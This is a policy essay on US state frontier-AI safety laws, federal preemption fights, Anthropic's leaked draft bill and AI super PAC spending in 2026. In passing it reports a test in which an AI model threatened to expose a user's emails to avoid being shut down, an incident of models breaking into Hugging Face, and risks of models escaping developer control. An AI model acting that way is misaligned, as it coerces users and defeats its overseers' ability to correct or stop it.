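IBM and Meta called the bill unworkable for small developers, according to the financial news site PYMNTS. Bores responded by pointing to the $100 million threshold. His answer is convincing, because a developer that spends $100 million on computing is small only in comparison with companies like IBM and Meta. The objection also doesn't explain most of Hochul's changes, since cutting the fines by 90 percent and dropping the limit on deployment helped the largest developers at least as much as anyone else.

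While the bill awaited Hochul's decision, Andreessen Horowitz raised a constitutional objection, as it had against SB 1047. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the firm, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. They thought that proposals in California and New York risked imposing out-of-state costs that far outweighed any local benefit, and that inaction by Congress gave states no authority to fill the gap.

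The amendments did little to address this objection. The final act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but that includes practically every model a large company sells to the American public. If Perault and Ramaswamy are right about the Constitution, the weakened act has a similar problem, though a court weighing the act's burdens against its benefits would find smaller burdens.

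In October, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the trade association CCIA compared the new California law with New York's bill in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). CCIA noted that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 as too broad and insufficiently based on risk. The comparison put the burden on New York to justify anything stricter.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law Hochul signed. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said the California and New York laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the new start date also gave the companies more time. The June text would have taken effect in the spring of 2026.

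### What Illinois added

Illinois legislators had several proposals to choose from in early 2026. Representative Daniel Didech proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which covered large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers. It would have required both to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and frontier developers to undergo outside audits.

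Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that was much more favorable to developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms, including those caused by carelessness, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer could have met the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked Newsom for a similar way to comply in August 2025, though without the shield from liability.

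The bill that passed, SB 315, included the audits from the first approach but not the child-protection plans or the shield. Senators replaced all of its original text before approving it on May 21, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the General Assembly completed its passage eight days later.

The main novelty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to view them on its premises and make no copies. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviation and assesses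 the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit mainly checks whether a company has kept the commitments in its own framework. If the framework commits the company to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and it skips the test before a hurried release, the auditor should catch it. If the framework commits the company only to "consider" such tests, the auditor has much less to find. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is apt, and it extends to a conflict of interest, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who will usually want to be hired again the following year.

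Illinois also made several smaller changes:

- Developers must send incident reports to the attorney general as well as to the state's emergency management agency.
- They must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make their claims about their models easier to verify.
- Illinois must accept compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of its own, but only if that law also requires independent audits. In New York, such a substitution covers only incident reporting.
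- Cities and counties may not regulate frontier models.

### Where the companies stood

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed SB 315 before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). This was a considerable change from the year before, when California removed yearly audits from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents.

Governor JB Pritzker presented the law as a victory over the industry's allies, although two of the leading developers wanted him to sign it. The Daily Herald quoted him saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". His description of those interests may fit some companies.

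Both companies probably had mixed reasons for endorsing SB 315. They already published frameworks, so an audit would cost them money but wouldn't force them to adopt a new policy, and rivals that had promised less would have to meet the same requirement. The law also gave them 18 months to prepare. SB 315 exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from the audit, so large companies could not easily use it against start-ups, although it is fair to suspect regulatory capture whenever large companies endorse a rule.

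The agreement soon broke down over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. Anthropic was at odds with Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. A company might support the Illinois audit and dislike this one because an evaluator who judges the danger of a model can embarrass a company that has kept every promise in its framework, and three such reviews a year could interfere with its release schedule.

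### One standard or a patchwork?

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three laws are. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as "essentially a national framework". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois has added to "an emerging patchwork".

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
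|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the framework duty | The developer's "approach" | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Voluntary | None required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in this act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
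| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

Crowell & Moring's description is more accurate for now. All three states use the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. Where they differ, a developer can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest rule. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline, and a framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy Illinois. The patchwork argument would be much stronger if one state required something that another prohibited. The remaining burden is duplicated paperwork, since a developer has to notify four state offices of an incident, file two sets of ownership statements and pay two sets of fees.

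Levi and colleagues could still be proved right, because New York's office can write its own rules, and courts or attorneys general in the three states may interpret identical wording differently. Ziosi and co-authors expect how California carries out SB 53 to matter well beyond the state, which is more likely if other states are applying nearly the same text.

### What the laws cost

John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank generally wary of regulation. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. He also values it for holding developers to their safety commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. If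 the laws mostly enforce companies' existing promises, the added cost should be modest.

Other advocates of light regulation disagree. The R Street Institute put the RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy, the "AI Terrible Ten". Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, warned that "costly regulations" in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York would derail the technology and impose a few states' will on the country. They wrote in 2025, before Illinois had a frontier law and while Colorado still planned to enforce its much broader act.

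AEI's earlier paper, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (March 2025), was more pessimistic. It put the possible cost of AI rules in the billions of dollars across the economy, using benchmarks such as California's privacy regulations. The two AEI publications conflict less than they seem to, because privacy rules reach a great many ordinary businesses, while the heaviest duties in the frontier laws reach only a handful of very large developers. The earlier figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of SB 53 or its successors.

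The burden of the Illinois audit is the largest open question. Technical auditors with the right experience are scarce, and no developer has yet had to pay for an audit under the law. Even a high fee would be small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but the staff time and the security risk of showing outsiders unredacted documents could matter more.

There is also disagreement about whether the burden should fall on these few developers. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, also written for AEI, Howell (2026) argues that developers cannot and should not manage the risks alone, and that the industries applying AI need as much attention. She has a point that many harms occur in those industries, but Colorado's experience suggests that regulating them would meet far more resistance.

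### Why the states converged

Industry lobbying probably explains why New York weakened the RAISE Act. The legislature had passed a limit on deployment and fines of up to $30 million. After the industry objected, the governor demanded changes that removed the limit and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The sponsors seem unlikely to have given up provisions they had just won without that pressure.

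The Illinois law came out stricter than either of its predecessors, which is hard to explain if the industry dictated the text. The industry would presumably have left out the audit or preferred Cunningham's liability shield.

The companies' wish for a single standard fits both states better. OpenAI had asked Newsom for harmonized rules, and a developer that already complied with SB 53 had good reason to prefer that a second state use the same definitions. Lawmakers also wanted a common standard, for their own reasons. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states made up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, which would give matching laws more weight than any single state's law. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the three laws look like "an intentionally coordinated set".

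The clearest evidence is in the wording, and it points to copying. New York repealed its own June text and put California's structure in its place, down to a legislative finding about developers "taking due care". Illinois then borrowed from both. Its framework section uses California's softer word, "approaches", while its penalties, its 72-hour deadline and its ownership statements match New York's. It even shares an apparent drafting slip with New York: both laws set fines for operating a "large frontier model" without filing a statement, though neither defines the term. (They define a frontier model and a large frontier developer.)

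SB 53 appealed to lawmakers in other states because a governor had signed it, while so many other bills had failed. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that state lawmakers had retreated from broader bills that governors vetoed or derailed, and had returned with more targeted ones. Copying SB 53 let New York's sponsors get a law past a reluctant governor, and it gave Illinois lawmakers a text to build on that major developers had already accepted.

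However, copying explains the wording better than it explains the general approach. New York, Michigan and California were all considering compulsory safety protocols by July 2025, before any governor had signed such a law, and all three bills drew partly on SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites the Michigan bill and a Massachusetts bill among the signs of an "emerging consensus" on published safety frameworks. Newsom's veto stopped SB 1047's limits on dangerous releases, but the bill's requirement to write and publish a safety plan spread to other states.

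New York and Illinois also copied a weakness in California's law, its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois legislators finished their work in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so they could not take the attack into account. OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under either state's law. New York's new office might be able to close the gap by requiring additional reports, but a developer could argue that the office has no power to go beyond the legislature's definition.

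## The attempt to override state AI laws from Washington

While New York and Illinois were copying California's law, much of the industry was asking the federal government to override state AI laws. Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to do this without setting federal rules for AI developers, and failed both times. President Trump then issued an executive order against the state laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a compromise in which states would lose some of their power over AI and the largest developers would face federal audits.

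### How preemption works

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes valid federal law binding on judges in every state. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. Even if it doesn't, a court may set aside a state law that a company cannot follow without breaking federal law, or that obstructs Congress's goals. Courts have also held that Congress regulates some subjects, such as the safety of nuclear plants, so thoroughly that states cannot add their own rules.

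Some federal laws set a minimum that states can exceed, while others limit or block what states can do. California can require a higher minimum wage than the federal one, but the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stops states from regulating airlines' prices. The federal government gave up most of its own control over fares at the same time. Congress chose to leave fares largely unregulated because it expected competition to keep them down. Anyone who wants to block state AI laws without replacing them needs a similar argument, and competition seems less likely to prevent an engineered virus than to keep fares down.

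Congress also cannot simply forbid state legislatures to pass laws. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states' legalizing sports betting for this reason in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A preemption law has to regulate private parties or give them rights, as the Airline Deregulation Act does by letting airlines set their own fares. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws could say that it gave developers such a right, but a state would have had a serious argument against the ban in court.

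Federal preemption became the industry's main request because defeating one state bill did not prevent another. Opponents of SB 1047 won a veto in 2024 but faced SB 53 a year later. Challenging state laws in court was also difficult. Andreessen Horowitz argued that state frontier laws violated the Commerce Clause, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court had rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. That left Congress to override the state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

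### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with some exceptions, including for laws that treated AI like any other technology. California's training-data law and Colorado's discrimination act would have been at risk before they took effect. The House passed the bill 215 to 214.

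The budget bill was attractive because Republicans could pass it in the Senate with a simple majority and no Democratic votes. But everything in such a bill has to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. A state that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for the moratorium, and Andreessen Horowitz supported it, but Anthropic did not. In a June 5 guest essay in the *New York Times*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to write transparency rules instead of freezing state regulation for a decade, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He described an internal test in which the company's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the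 operator canceled a plan to shut it down. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for such laws and for child safety, but she abandoned it after deciding the exceptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

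The Senate vote count exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision after his deal collapsed, and several of his colleagues still wanted a national rule. The moratorium failed because its supporters could not keep Republicans united. Republican states had also passed AI laws, and the bill offered nothing to replace them.

### The defense bill

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so party leaders often attach measures to it that would not pass alone. In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, looked for a way to add preemption to the bill, and Trump publicly called for one federal standard. Large developers and investors again wanted preemption, and a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz campaigned for a national law.

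The defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democrats. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose using it to override state AI laws, and Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida objected again. The leaders had not published an agreed text, so doubtful senators could not tell which state laws would survive or what developers would have to do in return. Scalise conceded in early December that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure, and the final version left it out.

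### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. NetChoice, the trade association that had fought SB 1047, welcomed the order. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but cannot repeal a state law that way, as DeSantis had pointed out that week. Each of the order's instructions therefore depends on a court, an existing statute or Congress.

| Who must act | Instruction | What limits it |
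|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws | Judges decide, and Congress has passed no general AI law for a state to contradict |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | The list does not make any law invalid |
| Commerce Department | Withhold some broadband money from states with such laws | Congress set the terms of the funding |
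| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones | Its authority covers communications, and may not extend to AI models |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make a model alter truthful output | Courts need not accept the explanation |
| White House advisers | Draft a national law that overrides state AI laws, but spares some areas such as child safety | Congress has to pass it |

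Trump targeted transparency laws as well as safety rules. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. xAI made the same First Amendment argument against California's training-data law. A Ninth Circuit ruling for the company would give the Justice Department a much stronger case against other disclosure laws, while a ruling against it would take away one of the department's main arguments.

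The threat to funding may have been more effective than the threat of lawsuits, since a state can lose money long before a judge rules. But it did not stop large states such as New York and Illinois. Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its audit requirement the following spring.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use or deploy the models.

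In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and pay up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's safety requirements. The bill defined catastrophic risk much as California does. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would also have faced audits twice a year. The Illinois law requires only one audit a year. On catastrophic risk specifically, the bill offered substantial requirements in exchange for overriding state laws, and this was possibly a good trade.

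The exchange was worse for training-data transparency. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. But it listed AB 2013, California's training-data law, as preempted rather than federalized, along with part of a California law on labeling AI-generated content. Artists who wanted to know what a model was trained on would have lost even the vague summary that AB 2013 provides.

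Part of the industry had asked for this kind of bargain. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a blueprint that a frontier developer, evidently OpenAI, published in the same week. The company proposed "reverse federalism," in which Congress would adopt the substance of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and then preempt the states. This offer was more generous than the company's 2025 request that California accept federal agreements in place of state rules.

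But other industry groups opposed the draft, as did civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Banks and software vendors had little to gain from the draft because it left in place the state laws on hiring, lending and housing that they found most troublesome.

Safety advocates objected for the opposite reason. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already run ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control over AI, but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. House Democrats publicly opposed the draft within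 hours.

Some critics also thought the ban would reach further than its sponsors intended. Development is hard to separate from use. A state law requiring companion chatbots to direct suicidal teenagers to help would regulate a product in use, but the developer might have to retrain a model to comply. A court would then have to decide whether the state was "specifically regulating" development.

In July, the sponsors narrowed their approach with the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would set national rules for audits, incident reports and risk assessments that vary with a developer's size, and its sponsors said it would avoid a patchwork of state regulations (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Congress had not passed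 it by early December.

By then preemption had also become an issue for voters. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026) compared it to the 1990s trade agreement that many American workers blame for lost jobs. He wrote that what he heard on the campaign trail suggested a deep divide between the public and the powerful over AI.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had set strict conditions for accepting preemption. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws had suited a time when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that it was now time for binding regulation modeled on aviation. Anthropic's proposal of the same name would have let the government block dangerous models. The company opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong, and said that any preemption should be "surgical".

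The draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices, which Politico published on October 16, was weaker than many people expected. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have had to come through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have assessed developers and their models, and developers could have paid them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

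Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. Both would have displaced the state frontier laws while sparing child safety laws, but Anthropic's version differed in several ways:

- Evaluators could have certified themselves, with no licensing and no federal standards. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.
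- To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have owed no deference to the department or to the evaluators.
- The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but had no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- State legislatures and courts could not have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk.

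Nathan Calvin, who defended SB 1047 in 2024 and is now at the advocacy group Encode, said Anthropic's draft bill made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make getting a court order against a frontier model harder than it was under existing law. If he was right, the draft would have replaced a power that states already had with a federal power that was difficult to use.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a fuller defense from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft put earlier proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. That is a reasonable concern about any government, and Hashim accepts that Anthropic had been the target of a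 "capricious executive branch". But a requirement that the danger be imminent, a skeptical court and a bar on state action together give developers a lot of protection.

Cimino also noted that the risk threshold came from California law. That law, SB 53, uses the threshold to decide which risks a developer must assess and write about, whereas Anthropic's draft used it to decide when the government could intervene. A model likely to kill 40 people would have fallen below the threshold for deaths. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold, and said that other legal powers would still apply.

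Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the preemption language to make clear that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, long known for promoting safety, was now on the defensive.

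### Amodei's November proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
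2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit would keep AI from taking over its own improvement. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.
5. The government would be able to slow the frontier as a whole, including by blocking training or releases.

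Amodei's position on preemption had also changed. In June, his company had been willing to accept narrow preemption in exchange for a strong law. He later wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That left room for exceptions, and he had not published a revised bill specifying any. He also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits if it had failed to take reasonable care.

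Other executives made related appeals the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). A few years earlier, Google and OpenAI had written letters opposing SB 1047.

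David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the many small, customized models businesses use could not support those costs. This is a fair objection to any law that applies the same duties to everyone. A hypothetical $5 million audit would be trivial for a company earning $10 billion but would ruin one earning $6 million.

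Anthropic's June proposal covered only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A business that customized a small model would have been exempt. Sacks would have a stronger case if Amodei's new rules dropped those limits, or if legislators later lowered them because small models proved dangerous, as some safety advocates already believe.

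The suspicion of capture fits the October draft better. A large company can also benefit from a mild national rule that prevents anyone from writing a stricter one. Some critics thought the November plan required too little of Anthropic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the plan a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research and an international agreement to slow down.

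### When does one national rule help?

A single national rule helps most when states make contradictory demands. If one state required developers to keep certain test records for five years and another required them to delete those records after one year, only Congress could resolve the conflict neatly. National rules also suit problems such as biological weapons, which federal agencies are better placed to judge than states are.

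The three states' frontier laws do not conflict in this way. Yet the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development, where the states mostly agreed, and left alone their laws on the use of AI, which vary much more. There is a good reason to regulate frontier models nationally, since the same model reaches every state, but that reason has more to do with expertise and stronger oversight than with conflicting rules.

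Cimino compared AI with nuclear power and high-risk medical devices, where federal law also displaces some state law. In two Supreme Court cases on medical devices, manufacturers got the benefit of preemption when a regulator had examined whether the product was safe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court refused this protection for a device that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared through a process much quicker than its full safety review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal law barred many state-law suits over a device that had gone through the full review.

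By that standard, the 2025 moratorium would have given companies the benefit without any examination. States would have lost laws on training data or discrimination, and Congress would not have replaced them. The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend because it would require licensed evaluators to assess the companies. Anthropic's October draft falls in between, since it required evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves.

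Even a strong federal law can become outdated. The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in SB 53's incident reporting within a year of the law taking effect. If federal law barred states from going further, California could not close such a gap, and everyone would have to wait for Congress. The June draft's three-year limit would have reduced the problem, though AI can change a lot in three years. Hashim complained that Anthropic's draft had no such flexibility, because Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counted as a safe model.

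States can reduce duplication without losing their power to act. Illinois, for example, has agreed to accept compliance with an equivalent federal law. A company would then file one set of documents, and Illinois could still enforce its own rules if Congress repealed or weakened the federal ones. This answers much of the complaint about paperwork, but it would not satisfy a company that mainly objects to strict rules.

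A federal minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in place may still be politically hard to pass. Cimino said some members of Congress have deep reservations about AI legislation that does not limit regulation elsewhere, so supporters of federal audits might have to give up some state laws to get them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on December 2 a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate still had competing views of that bargain. Unless Congress acts, the state laws remain in force, which gives companies that want national rules a reason to offer more in exchange.

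## Election spending by the AI industry in 2026

After Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025, some of its supporters tried to change who sat in Congress. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million of AI industry money on House and Senate races in 2026. Most of the money came from two rival camps, one of which wanted stronger regulation.

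### The two networks and Meta

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The network advocates light regulation and one national standard. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

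The founders of Leading the Future modeled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used to reward allies and punish critics in 2024. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, was also a Fairshake spokesman, according to Fortune (2025).

Reporters often link the network to OpenAI, but the company said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never given to a super PAC and that the Brockmans were acting personally. OpenAI supported New York's RAISE Act while its president was helping to pay for attacks on one of the act's authors.

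Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future and push for stronger safeguards. It has one arm for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and another for Republicans, Defending Our Values. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards, according to WYSU (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

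Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), so it is inaccurate to say that Anthropic paid for the ads. But a gift that covers a group's policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

Neither side is very open about where its money comes from. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, according to a news report reprinted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

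Meta built its own operation for state elections. It put $65 million into two super PACs, the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). The company said it wanted to counter a flood of burdensome AI bills from state governments. Funding state candidates was a more direct way to oppose those bills than trying to elect a Congress that might override state laws.

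Results in California suggest that technology money has more effect in obscure races. San José's mayor, Matt Mahan, ran for governor with more than $34 million in donations and outside spending, much of it from Silicon Valley, and won less than 4 percent of the primary vote. Two other new committees with Silicon Valley ties focused on the state legislature, and 11 of their 12 candidates got through the primary. Both results come from Phoenix Project's *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*, which is hostile to this kind of spending. Advertising may matter more in Assembly races because few voters know much about the candidates, but the committees may also have picked likely winners.

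### What the totals count

Several very different totals appear in coverage of the election, partly because some of them add cryptocurrency money.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $79 million | AI super PACs only, in 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First only, in the primaries |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |
| $65 million | Meta's contributions to its two committees for state races |

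The first and third totals come from Molly White, who runs the tracker Tech Influence Watch. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the combined sum to cryptocurrency. Most of what newspapers called the technology industry's election spending was therefore unrelated to AI laws.

Even the AI-only totals leave out some money. Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in Congress. Public First Action gave $3.5 million to Abundant Future, a group that backed him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The tracker excludes that gift from its $2.01 million total for California because the support was indirect, though including it would nearly triple the total.

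### The fight over Alex Bores

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that other groups that favored AI safety brought the total on his side to $19 million.

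The attack ads were about Bores's old job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration agency ICE. Bores had cited ethical concerns when he left, according to Fortune (2026), and his campaign called the ads false and defamatory. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's donors.

Bores finished second to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher. Lasher led 39 to 35 percent with 85 percent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers. On election night he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

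Neither network clearly succeeded. Leading the Future kept a legislator who wrote an AI safety law out of Congress, but the winner was a co-sponsor of the same law. Public First's side lost despite outspending its rival by more than two to one.

The ads' effect is also hard to judge. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and argued that the backlash nearly carried him to victory, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Bores would probably have gained some support anyway as voters got to know him, and $19 million of friendly advertising must have helped. Lasher also benefited from being the retiring congressman's chosen successor and from the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor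 Wins New York Primary*.

Vlasto did not claim credit for the defeat. He said Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Bores later said the spending had at least drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

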